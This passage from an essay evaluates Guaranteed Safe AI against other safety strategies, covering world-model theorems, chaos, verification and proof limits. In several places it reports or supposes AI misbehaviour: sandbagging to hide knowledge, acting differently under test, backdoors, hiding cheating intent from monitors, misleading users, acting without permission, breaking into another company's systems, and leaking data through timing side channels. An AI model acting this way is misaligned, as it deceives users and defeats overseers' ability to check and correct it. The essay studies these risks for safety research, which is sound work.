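Their method makes the agent choose between two bets. Suppose a relay sticks on 30% of presses, and an observer wants to estimate that rate. The observer tells the agent to turn left or right and then press the relay 100 times. The agent succeeds if it turned left and the relay sticks at most k times, or if it turned right and the relay sticks more than k times. The chance of at most 29 sticks is 46%, and the chance of at most 30 is 55%, so a perfect agent turns right for every k up to 29 and left from 30 onwards. By varying k, the observer sees the switch at 30 and infers that the relay sticks about 30 times in 100.

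The table shows the largest error that the formula allows in the estimate of this 30%, in percentage points.

| Failure rate δ | Goals with 101 sub-goals | Goals with 10,001 sub-goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 20.5 | 2.0 |

An agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on very long goals reveals more about its environment than a perfect agent does on shorter ones. The proof doesn't depend on how developers built or trained the agent, so it also covers agents that were never given an explicit world model.

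Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals no matter how long they trained, so the formula guaranteed nothing. The average error of the reconstructed table still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

They also conclude that if nobody can feasibly learn how some part of the world works, no agent can be guaranteed to succeed at long tasks there, which supports the dilemma. The agent would have to learn as it went along, and could learn only as fast as the world responded.

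According to Richens and colleagues, the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby (1970) proves much less than the claim it is known for, that anything able to control a system must in some sense be a model of it. The theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that makes its surroundings as orderly as possible must always respond to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpret that fixed response as a model, but it could be the same response to every state, so a controller that always sends "off" could count as a model of the heated tank.

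### How far does the theorem support the argument?

The newer theorem is a substantial result about general agents, but its assumptions leave out much of what makes AI dangerous. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false in a world with irreversible harm, such as a burst tank or an extinct species. It also assumes that the probabilities of moving between states never change, but people change their behaviour in response to what an AI does.

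The formula is weakest for rare events, and safety guarantees are often about events as rare as one in a million. Suppose the relay sticks once in a million presses. Even for a perfect agent that handles goals with 101 sub-goals, the estimate of that probability could be off by about 141 in a million. Reducing the error to one in a million would require an agent that handles goals with about two million sub-goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent may not need to learn low-probability transitions at all.

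An accurate table also doesn't guarantee an accurate long-range forecast. A forecaster can know the rule x → 4x(1 − x) perfectly and still be unable to predict the state at step 40. Because δ measures the agent against the best possible agent, an agent that succeeds 1% of the time counts as perfect if no agent could do better. The theorem therefore links knowledge to relative skill, while step 1 of the argument is about reliability.

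Most importantly, the theorem assumes an agent that is good at a wide range of goals. An observer can reconstruct the probability that an action leads to a state only if the agent is competent at goals involving that action and that state. A catastrophe might require competence at only one goal. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at achieving immediate results without an observer being able to learn anything about these probabilities from its choices.

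*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and can't see the whole state. The extension requires δ to be below one half. A further result, for agents that don't randomize, needs far fewer goals than the original theorem.

Cifuentes points out that, oddly, the extended theorem applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. This works because the goals refer to the hidden states, and after the first choice the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random until the right state comes up. It can achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it would not need to know the hidden world. Cifuentes notes that the theorem might also fail if the agent had to act quickly. A real AI planning a takeover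 probably couldn't keep moving at random indefinitely.

### One plan that works, or every outcome of a plan

Even if a dangerous AI must have an accurate model, a verifier may need a different one. The AI needs to find one plan that achieves its goal, while the verifier has to show that none of a plan's effects will be unacceptably harmful.

Suppose an AI wants to clear a lake of weeds. It needs to know that a certain chemical kills weeds, and it can model that very well. To certify the plan, a verifier also needs to know what the chemical does to the fish, the drinking water and the people downstream. An AI with no reason to care about these effects has no reason to learn about them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model needs to reproduce only the properties of reality that are relevant to its purpose. The quantities in the safety specification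 may be irrelevant to the AI's purpose, so its model may leave them out.

The two tasks also require different levels of accuracy. Suppose an AI has ten independent ways to break into a computer network, each with an even chance of success, and nobody notices failed attempts. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. The AI is very likely to succeed even though its model can't predict which attempts will work, whereas a verifier that approved plans with only an even chance of being safe would provide no useful guarantee.

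In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple writes that only an argument covering every situation can rule out failure in new ones. He doesn't expect anyone to have enough information to prove that a catastrophe is impossible, so he proposes guaranteed limits on its probability. Such a limit still has to account for every route to catastrophe, and an AI's success with one plan doesn't show that anyone knows the other routes.

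The gap is smaller when the AI intends the harm. If a plan works by shutting down a country's power supply, the AI has to know that its actions will do this. A verifier with the same knowledge would detect the danger.

### Does chaos limit the AI as well?

Anything that makes the world hard for a verifier to predict also makes it hard for an AI to predict. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for AI Impacts, develops this idea by considering an AI with unlimited intelligence, memory and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Such an AI could not play tic-tac-toe much better than people do, because the game is too easy. It also could not do much better than people at tasks that are too hard for anyone to do well, and chaos creates such tasks. Some uncertainty about the present always remains, so extra intelligence soon stops improving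 forecasts of chaotic systems.

In a companion essay, Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the machine's disks. Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by about 240 million, enough to expand it from the size of an atom to the size of a disk.

AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to stories in which an AI says something to its user that slightly changes the user's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a long chain of events that leads to factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts considers such a plan impossible because some link in the chain would be chaotic, though it adds that few people's concerns about AI depend on this kind of story. It also estimates that chaos in neurons typically has a Lyapunov time of less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even the best possible copy would soon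 behave differently from the original, so an AI could not perfect a manipulative message by testing it on a simulation of its target.

One of the two main replies to these arguments, *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, argues that the same reasoning would wrongly show that humans can't plan effectively either. The useful question is therefore how much predictable structure people have yet to discover, and chaos theory doesn't answer it. The recent progress of AI forecasters suggests that there is more to find.

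The other reply is that an agent can avoid what it can't predict. Expert pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim for a ramp that sends it back to them, which keeps it away from the disks. Heninger describes this strategy himself. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the version of his essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the strategy refutes the claim that chaos limits a player's skill. In the commenter's example, an agent has two possible actions. One leads into total chaos, and the other always earns the highest reward. The agent will always choose the second and never needs to learn anything about the first.

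This example also weakens step 2, because an AI with a single goal can be perfectly reliable while knowing nothing about most of the world, as long as it can stay in the part it knows. The example is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because their agent would also have to be good at goals that require the first action.

Heninger and Johnson, writing for AI Impacts, anticipate some of these points. They acknowledge that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos from a system or steer it, and that it is hard to prove that a system with many variables is chaotic at all. They also suggest that any intelligent planner will prefer to make the world less chaotic, because that makes planning easier. They compare this with the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned forests and cities tend to be simpler than ones that grow without a plan.

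An AI that can't avoid chaos may still be able to correct its course, as the pond manager did with weekly nudges. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that this works only while the intervention continues, because a chaotic system soon stops behaving as intended once its controller loses contact with it. If so, people could reduce the danger by limiting what an AI can observe and how often it can act.

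Chaos therefore offers some protection against plans that need a precise outcome far in the future, such as a particular official making a particular decision next year. It offers much less against plans that succeed under many outcomes. When a verifier needs a forecast that an attacker doesn't, chaos weakens the guarantee more than it reduces the danger. For example, someone who wants a harmful organism to spread may not need to know which way the wind will blow, but a verifier may need to know this to show that a useful organism will never reach a certain forest.

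If an AI's plan relies on predictable processes, a verifier can more easily predict the plan's main effects too. A verifier can also require predictability by rejecting any plan whose effects on the quantities in the specification depend on chaotic motion. But this helps only if the verifier can recognize such plans, and it would rule out useful work in domains where chaos is unavoidable.

### Harm without a reliable plan

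Step 1 covers only some of the dangers. Dalrymple and colleagues say that "many" of the most worrying scenarios in which people lose control of AI involve reliable planning, so others may not. Their paper also uses a danger scale from the AI company Anthropic, on which a system reaches the third level if it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse, even if it can do little on its own.

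When someone misuses an AI, that person does the planning, and the AI might supply only one missing piece, such as a recipe for a poison. The AI's knowledge of chemistry shows that a good model of the chemistry is possible. But a guarantee about outcomes would also depend on modeling what the person will do with the recipe, and knowledge of chemistry is no evidence that anyone can do that.

The argument can fail completely when the catastrophe is an accident. An AI that sets lending rules might cause a financial crisis because its model of the economy is poor. Its ability to do damage comes from the authority people have given it, not from skill at prediction. The danger suggests that the AI's model is inaccurate, so it isn't evidence that an accurate one is available.

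Even deliberate harm doesn't always require long-range prediction. For example, an AI agent trying to break into a company's computers could test one weakness after another, choosing each step based on the result of the last.

### Could a verifier use the model inside the AI?

Step 4 requires people to obtain a model that might exist only inside the AI. Richens and colleagues are optimistic about this. They acknowledge the worry that agents will become capable faster than people can learn to model complex environments, and propose extracting the model from the agent itself. The guaranteed accuracy of the extracted model improves as the agent gets better at long tasks, so people would get better models as agents became more dangerous. They leave developing methods that work at a large scale to future research.

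Scale is a serious obstacle. The test world used by Richens and colleagues has 2,000 probabilities to estimate. A world described by just 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states, so nobody could list the probabilities one by one. The observer also has to describe the states before asking the agent to reach them. If an AI had discovered a new mechanism of disease, people who had never thought of it would not know which goals to set. The theorem proves only that the agent's behaviour contains the information. Richens and colleagues caution that it doesn't show how, or whether, the agent uses that information to plan.

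It would also be hard to know whether to trust the extracted model. The formula requires a known failure rate δ, which compares the agent with the best possible agent. Calculating the best agent's performance generally requires the same probabilities that the method is supposed to find. An AI could also choose badly on purpose to hide what it knows, in which case its failure rate would be high and the extracted model could be badly wrong.

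Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, accept something close to step 2 but describe a view of system safety that rejects step 4. They write that every interactive system needs a model of its world to calculate effective behaviour. In self-driving cars and many other applications, machine learning builds that model from sensor data. On the view they describe, nobody can assure that such a model is accurate, even though the car needs one to drive.

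A verifier that used the AI's own model would also share the AI's mistakes. If the model doesn't include the fact that a chemical is poisonous to fish, the verifier won't detect the danger. The model could help expose a harmful intention, but it would be much less useful for preventing an accident.

The last problem is that a good model might become available only once a dangerous AI has been built, because that AI's existence is the argument's evidence that such a model is possible. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* similarly says that much of the wider plan won't work until AI systems are so good that the plan would no longer matter, but still sees some value in it, mainly in using AI to improve software security. Developers could try to build good models earlier with weaker or more specialized systems, but the argument is no reason to expect them to succeed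 in time.

### Which part of the argument survives?

A narrower claim withstands these objections. If an AI can reliably cause a particular catastrophe on purpose, some regularity in the world must connect its behaviour to that outcome. A model that captured this regularity could predict the catastrophe, even if the AI corrected its course along the way and nobody could predict its individual steps. Similarly, a spectator can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without predicting any of its moves.

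For any catastrophe that an AI can plan and carry out, a model that gives warning of it is possible in principle. This helps a verifier reject a plan, but approving a plan requires a model that is sound for every route to unacceptable harm, including routes the AI has not foreseen. The AI's ability to follow one route does not show that such a model exists.

A critic who fears that an AI could reliably seize control of a country's economy can't also claim that no model could be accurate enough to predict the takeover. But the critic can consistently believe that an AI might wreck the economy by mistake and that nobody could prove beforehand that it wouldn't.

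## Does every other safety strategy rest on assumptions about the world too?

A critic who thinks nobody can prove that an AI won't wreck an economy still has to say what people should do instead. The third reply by Dalrymple and colleagues is that the critic's objection counts just as much against every alternative. It contains a weak claim and a strong one:

- Weak: any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit.
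- Strong: if no world model can be accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either.

The strong claim doesn't follow from the weak one, though Dalrymple and colleagues present it as a restatement. Even if every strategy rests on assumptions, some could rest on much safer ones. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is more cautious. "Short of a solution of ambitious alignment", she writes, it isn't clear that GS AI needs more assumptions than other approaches, or more contentious ones. Ambitious alignment roughly means giving an AI aims so good that nobody has to restrain it, so her exception covers one of the main alternatives to GS AI.

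### What would break each strategy?

Developers who evaluate an AI before release assume that it will behave in use as it did in the tests. Testers would find a rare failure if they could run the AI for long enough, but an AI that behaves well only during tests would pass a test of any length. Some models can already tell tests from real use and change their behaviour, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the report's press release, carried by the news agency AAP. Dalrymple and colleagues add that someone could plant a backdoor, which is bad behaviour set off by a hidden trigger, and that testers would find it extremely hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

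Other developers hope to train an AI to have good aims. They assume that the training rewards what people really want, and that the AI will keep pursuing it in new situations. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out such assumptions unusually clearly. In debate training, AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides who is right. The sketch assumes that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough, and a developer then has to defend four claims:

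1. Training has come close to an equilibrium, where no debater could gain much by playing differently.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the AI makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. As training continues during use, the error rate doesn't drift above a limit ε.
4. An AI with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Only the fourth claim is about the world rather than the AI and its judges. To show that an AI can safely be wrong once in 1,000 answers, the developer has to know what people will do with the answers and how much harm the worst answer could cause. If the AI advises a government on lending rules, the developer faces the same problem a GS AI verifier would.

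Training can also fail to produce the intended aims. OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, and its head of safety systems explained why in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Compared with its predecessor, the model more often misled users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

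Interpretability researchers study an AI's inner workings to find out what it is trying to do, assuming that they can read whatever drives the dangerous behaviour. A simpler method is to monitor the reasoning that many models write out before they act. OpenAI notes that this works less well when a model leaves out its intention to cheat, and training can teach a model to do that. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that OpenAI therefore advises developers not to show this reasoning to the automated graders that score a model's work. Even a perfect reading of an AI's intentions would miss accidents, such as harm from lending rules that the AI wrongly believes are safe.

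A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues note in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that aviation and nuclear power already use them. Relying on a safety case means assuming that it covers every serious danger and that its evidence still holds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any further reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Bu Shuqing describes two precautions against a false assumption: a colleague writes a dissenting report looking for holes in the argument, and training stops if a discovery, such as a new security flaw, could invalidate it.

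OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. This argument resembles the complexity objection to world models, but it concerns the complexity of the AI rather than the world around it.

The weak claim is therefore true of all four strategies. But Dalrymple and colleagues overstate the case when they call the critics' objection "fully general". Chaos and social complexity are reasons to distrust a model of the weather or an economy, but not direct reasons to distrust a claim about what a program is trying to do. Developers can copy an AI, restart it from the same state and inspect every number inside it, which nobody can do with an economy. This advantage has been modest so far, since even developers often find it hard to predict how their models will behave,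 according to a passage of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that appears in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

### Do some assumptions fail more safely than others?

| Strategy | Assumption that would break it | If the assumption is false | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | The AI behaves in use as it did in tests | People release a dangerous AI that has good test results | Perhaps only after harm |
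| Training for good aims | The AI learned the intended aims and keeps them in new situations | The AI may work against people in many places at once | Tests may reveal it, unless the AI hides it |
| Interpretability | Researchers can read whatever drives dangerous behaviour | A harmful plan passes inspection | Rarely, because a plan nobody can read looks like no plan |
| Safety case | The argument covers every serious danger | Nobody prepares for the danger it left out | A reviewer may find the gap before an incident does |
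| GS AI | The world model is sound for the quantities in the specification | The verifier approves a harmful action with a valid proof | A runtime monitor may detect it, if sensors record the error in time |

Counting assumptions is a poor way to compare strategies, because anyone can split one assumption into two. How the assumptions combine matters more. The debate argument needs all four of its claims to be true. If each independently had a 90% chance, the chance of all four being true would be 66%. GS AI has the same weakness, because the model, the specification and the verifier all have to be right.

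Layers of protection combine in the opposite way, since harm gets through only if every layer fails. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then adopted more layers, concluding that it should not rely only on sandboxing, which confines a model to an isolated computer environment. But layers can fail together, as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's test did. If 5% of dangerous actions come from a model that can hide from every layer, at least 5% get through, however many layers there are.

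Bad aims are an especially dangerous failure because an AI may carry them into every task it does and may look for ways around the other safeguards. By contrast, a wrong figure for a tank's heating rate affects one tank and can't act to avoid detection.

It can also be hard to tell whether an assumption has failed. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organizations assess its models and safeguards, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will test whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during use inside the company, and whether people could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. A record with no attempts is reassuring only if an attempt would have shown up in it. A world model has some advantage here because its wrong predictions about measured quantities are easy to see. An overcautious model is also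 easy to notice, because the verifier keeps blocking useful work.

### Can anyone make an AI safe without an accurate model?

The strong claim depends on the word "ensure". To ensure an outcome, someone must be able to justify great confidence in it, partly through some belief about how the AI's outputs lead to outcomes. The strong claim is almost true by definition if any such belief counts as a world model, but it is less secure if a world model has to be an explicit mathematical description, as it does in GS AI. For example, doctors had decades of evidence that aspirin was reasonably safe before anyone discovered how it works. The weak claim still holds in this case, because the doctors were assuming that future patients would resemble past ones.

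People can also make an outcome likely without being able to ensure it. Suppose an AI manages a hospital's supplies through a crisis that nobody foresaw, and careful training has cut its chance of a disastrous decision from 20% to 2%. The patients are much safer, even if no one can prove it to a regulator who insists on a guarantee. The strong claim is not an argument against improvements of this kind.

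An AI with good aims might handle unexpected events better than a verifier, because the verifier's model has to allow for them beforehand, while the AI only has to recognise them when they happen. It can then stop, ask for help or choose a gentler course. Similarly, a shipowner who can't forecast the storms on a long voyage can still hire a careful captain.

But good aims don't supply missing knowledge, and a careful captain can still hit an uncharted reef. People would also need evidence that the AI's aims are good, and that evidence would come from tests and interpretability, with all their assumptions. Good aims also might not keep people in charge. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes a post in which OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warn that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control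 if it far exceeded human understanding. The example of the captain shows that a strategy can help where no good model exists, but not that it can ensure safety there.

Altman and Brockman propose that developers delay more powerful systems until they can show that their safeguards are sufficient. Delaying assumes that competitors will delay too and that developers can measure when a model has reached a dangerous level, though it doesn't require anyone to predict what those systems would do. Anews reports that OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations, but a small improvement in perplexity might not correspond to a small increase in danger.

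### Specifications that need no world model

Some specifications concern only a system's inputs and outputs, so a proof can cover them without describing what happens afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a machine that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials. Another is an AI that translates a program from C into Rust. The proof has to show that the two programs behave identically and that the new one lacks certain kinds of security flaw. It depends on which inputs are allowed and what an attacker can do, but not on what the program is for.

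These proofs avoid both chaos and social complexity. They show that people can sometimes choose a narrower specification instead of needing a better model. This is consistent with the strong claim, because even a nearly empty world model is accurate enough for such a specification.

That choice then depends on beliefs about the world. A proof about the login system doesn't cover a thief who has stolen someone's password. If a C program opens a dam's gates too late, a perfect translation of it will too. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest AI chips that provably work only in permitted places. A proof could show that the chip shuts down when it receives a location outside the permitted area, but not that the location it receives is correct, because that depends on the world outside the chip.

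### Proving properties of the policy

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge another alternative that uses no separate world model. Researchers would use automated interpretability tools to turn a black-box AI into a policy that people can read, then prove safety properties of that policy directly. This may be easier where researchers can't build a good world model, but it may also be harder, because a policy can be more complicated than the world it acts in, just as good chess play is more complicated than the rules. Dalrymple and colleagues consider it an empirical question which approach is easier in a given domain.

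In social domains, unlike in chess, the policy can be much simpler than the world it acts on. "Refuse any loan above four times the applicant's income" is a complete, readable lending policy, but the economy it affects is very complicated. A verifier can prove that the policy treats two applicants with the same income alike, but not that it won't cause a housing crash, because that depends on borrowers and banks. A readable policy therefore removes the need for a world model only when the specification is about the AI's behaviour and not its effects.

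### Does stating an assumption make people safer?

In other safety-critical industries, developers who calculate the probability of an accident have to state every assumption behind the estimate, and regulators can challenge any of them. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that GS AI would allow the same oversight. For example, if one assumption is that a minute of heating adds at most 3 degrees, an inspector can measure whether that is true. Companies or governments that distrust each other could also check the same proof independently, much as the parties to some nuclear treaties verify each other's compliance.

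The debate sketch and Apollo's assessment make their assumptions explicit in ordinary language, although Ammann writes that explicit assumptions distinguish GS AI from other approaches. A formal model also lets a computer check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, so the auditor can concentrate on the premises. That advantage shrinks if the premises are thousands of machine-written statements about an economy. In either format, writers can't list assumptions they don't know they are making.

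Auditors also need access to the evidence. According to Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say which questions it was unable to assess.

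The case against the word "guarantee" is that it may lead people to relax other precautions. Suppose 2% of an AI's plans are dangerous and human reviewers catch three quarters of those, so 0.5% of all plans are dangerous and get through. A verifier that independently catches half of the dangerous plans would reduce this to 0.25%. But if managers see the word "guaranteed" and dismiss the reviewers, the figure rises to 1%, twice the rate with reviewers alone.

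This example is invented, but the worry behind it is reasonable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of "automation bias", the tendency to trust an AI's results without enough scrutiny, as heise online reports in *AI Safety Report 2026*. That warning concerns AI tools in general, but people could also put too much trust in a certificate from an automated verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to combine GS AI with testing and other methods.

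Regulators could reduce the danger by requiring each guarantee to include its main assumption. An operator who reads "The tank stays below 80 °C as long as no minute of heating adds more than 3 degrees" knows to watch how fast the tank heats up, which they couldn't learn from "99.9% safe."

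## Where have model-based guarantees been obtained, and did the models hold?

An operator who knows what a guarantee assumes can watch for that assumption to fail. Software engineers have some experience of this, because they have proved programs correct, put them to use and let attackers try to break them. There is much less evidence from physical systems. It includes a bet over a lock and a British research programme that changed direction before funding a second round of physical applications.

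### Verified software under attack

The best-known success is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. Its developers formally proved that its code meets its specification. Teams in HACMS, a programme run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, then put verified components, including seL4, into real systems and had attackers try to break in. The components held up under sustained attack, even on a manned helicopter, according to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a research programme she directs.

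That verdict isn't independent, because her programme belongs to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, led HACMS (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* goes further and credits HACMS with showing that formal methods can "eliminate all exploitable bugs". This can be true only of bugs in the verified code, because a proof about a program assumes that the processor and memory carry out instructions as specified, which they don't always do.

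Chip companies have mostly used formal methods to check digital circuits, which leaves out physical effects like the one exploited by the Rowhammer attack. In this attack, a program accesses certain rows of a memory chip in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows. Attackers can use the flipped bits to discover cryptographic keys, and chips become more vulnerable as manufacturers pack memory more densely. Steve Omohundro describes the attack in the comments under *Provably Safe AI*, an online post that proposes formal verification projects. He expects a full solution to need a model of the chip's electromagnetic and material physics.

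A gatekeeper that admits only programs proven never to write outside their own memory could still admit one that uses Rowhammer to change another program's data. Omohundro doesn't claim that anyone has used the attack against seL4, but any proof about software has the same gap unless it also covers the memory chip.

Machines can also leak information through side channels, such as the time they take to respond. Ammann proposed limiting an AI to one bit per problem by having it either give the only correct answer or decline. A commenter under her post pointed out that the AI could still send information by varying how quickly it responds or how much energy it uses. If an observer could tell 1,000 different delays apart, there would be 2,000 combinations of delay and response, so each response could carry about 11 bits.

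Operators could close the timing channel by releasing every response after the same fixed delay. This would change the machine to fit the existing model, so they wouldn't need a better model of the timing. Verification has worked well for computers partly because engineers can often change them in this way, which they can't do with the atmosphere.

The program that checks proofs can have bugs too. A contributor to the online discussion *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug* describes how someone used a bug in a proof checker to produce a false proof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Everyone who reviewed the proof, including the AI model Claude, could see that it was invalid. The contributor predicts that within a year a false proof of this kind will get past both human and AI reviewers, though another participant disputes this. The risk is greater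 for GS AI than for mathematics, because a dangerous AI would have a reason to look for such bugs.

The effort of proving software correct has limited verification more than these failures have. Ammann writes that this effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. She expects AI to change this by writing the proofs. If it does, the remaining risk will lie mostly in the specifications and assumptions, and her plan includes tools to help people check those.

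### Proving the software and proving the landing

Dickson's example of the Perseverance rover shows the difference between a guarantee about code and a guarantee about what the code controls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lander is falling towards Mars at 80 metres per second, and its software must start the engines at a height of 800 metres. The engines accelerate it upwards at 7.7 metres per second squared and gravity pulls it down at 3.7, so it slows by 4 metres per second every second. It needs 80²/(2 × 4) = 800 metres to stop, so it stops just as it reaches the ground.

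If the engines deliver 10% less thrust, the lander slows by only 3.23 metres per second every second and hits the ground at about 126 km/h, even though the software behaves exactly as its proof guarantees. To prove that the landing will succeed, engineers also need a justified lower limit on the thrust, and limits on the wind and the slope of the ground. They can measure the thrust on a test stand, but they can't test a lander at the site beforehand.

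Perseverance's safe landing in 2021 is good evidence for the engineering as a whole, but the proof covers only the software.

The Mars landers also didn't face an attacker looking for weak points in their design. Omohundro points out that mechanical engineers have reliable models of how steel beams bend, but someone who can tamper with a beam's manufacture can make those models wrong. He concludes that formal models have to include the ways an adversary could break the assumptions of ordinary engineering. A good safety record for bridges or landers is therefore weaker evidence about a system that a powerful AI is trying to defeat.

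### A bet on an unpickable lock

Hatfield-Dodds has bet that guarantees are hard to extend from software to physical objects. *Provably Safe AI* suggests building a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this project "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, or that it would fail in design, manufacture or use. A co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepted, staking $1,000 against his $10,000.

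They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has produced a formally verified design, with a proof that nobody can pick the lock mechanically, and at least three matching copies exist.
- The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys that are all secure, and people trying to pick the lock can study it in advance.
- If such a lock exists, the co-author wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick it by the end of 2027 and all have failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds.
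- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone really produced the lock, each side gives half its stake to charity.

A lock is an easy test case for advocates because it has few moving parts, follows well-understood mechanics, and involves neither chaotic dynamics nor social behavior. Even so, the commenters had trouble with the specification. One asked what counts as picking, and another replied that defining it is a large part of the difficulty, because any definition will have holes that nobody anticipated. A third raised the case of a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and cuts that adjust electronically.

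Omohundro suggests addressing such worries with a better lock design. In today's locks, the same parts sense the key's shape and check whether it is correct, and lockpickers exploit this. If engineers separated sensing from checking, the part an attacker can reach would contain no information about the correct key. The proof would then have to cover the barrier between the two parts, which is easier than listing every possible tool an attacker might use.

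In a later comment, the co-author put their chance of winning below 10%. They had expected at least one relevant physical project to start within six months, and none had. They did not concede because they were unsure how much AI alone could speed up the work. Hatfield-Dodds's terms count a lack of attempts in his favour, so he could win outright at the end of 2026 just because nobody tried. His win would therefore be weak evidence that a proof about a lock is impossible.

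Hatfield-Dodds also offered to bet against another project on the list, which required useful bounds on computations by AI chips. People write the rules for these chips, but the same calculation can give different results between runs, because the chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first and then 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

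Omohundro replied that a proof only has to bound all the possible results, not predict which will occur. Another commenter answered that for the large AI models now in use, those bounds would become too wide to prove anything useful. A proof that covers every order of arithmetic operations also covers the order an attacker would choose. The commenter thinks an attacker with that much control could make the model behave dangerously. If so, the safety claim would be false and no method could prove it. Developers would have to assume that no attacker controls the rounding.

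Omohundro would avoid the problem by having his gatekeeper check the large model's output instead of the model itself. The commenter thought this would almost certainly be too uncompetitive to use for every dangerous application. They were arguing about a machine whose designers know every rule it follows, so closed systems are not always easy to verify.

### Closed domains and open ambitions

Hatfield-Dodds objects more broadly that advocates cite closed domains to argue that GS AI is feasible, but open ones to argue that it is important. He concedes that the two arguments often come from different people. He notices that advocates similarly switch between presenting GS AI as a complement to existing safety work and calling that work irresponsible and inadequate.

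In the comments under *Provably Safe AI*, he explains that he turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, partly because he thinks safety belongs to a whole system, including the people around it. He challenges advocates to write a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory that would block unsafe outcomes without also blocking the biologist Kevin Esvelt's work. The same test would apply to the "bioengineering agent" in the 2024 paper.

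He made the charge in a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and the closest thing to an answer is in the post itself. Ammann accepts that GS AI best suits well-understood domains without much chaos, but argues that guarantees in narrow domains can still reduce broad risks. If engineers verified the software and hardware behind power, water and transport, a hostile person or a rogue AI would have fewer ways to do serious damage. She adds that one workflow could produce many narrow guarantees, which together might cover a lot.

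This is a good answer for infrastructure, because both halves of the argument are now about the same closed systems. But verified software makes a target harder to attack, while the original proposal was to show that an AI's own actions are safe. One commenter objected that better software security would be welcome but "not really an AI safety agenda". Another replied that a safe AI is little use if someone can steal a copy and misuse it, and that leading AI companies are nowhere near able to stop a determined state from doing so.

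Guarantees for separate systems also don't automatically combine into a guarantee for all of them together. Suppose a verified controller is allowed to cut power to a district for three hours to protect the grid, while a verified system at a hospital there assumes that no power cut lasts longer than one hour. Both proofs are valid, but patients could still die. Someone has to check each system's assumptions against what the other systems may do, which requires a model of how they interact.

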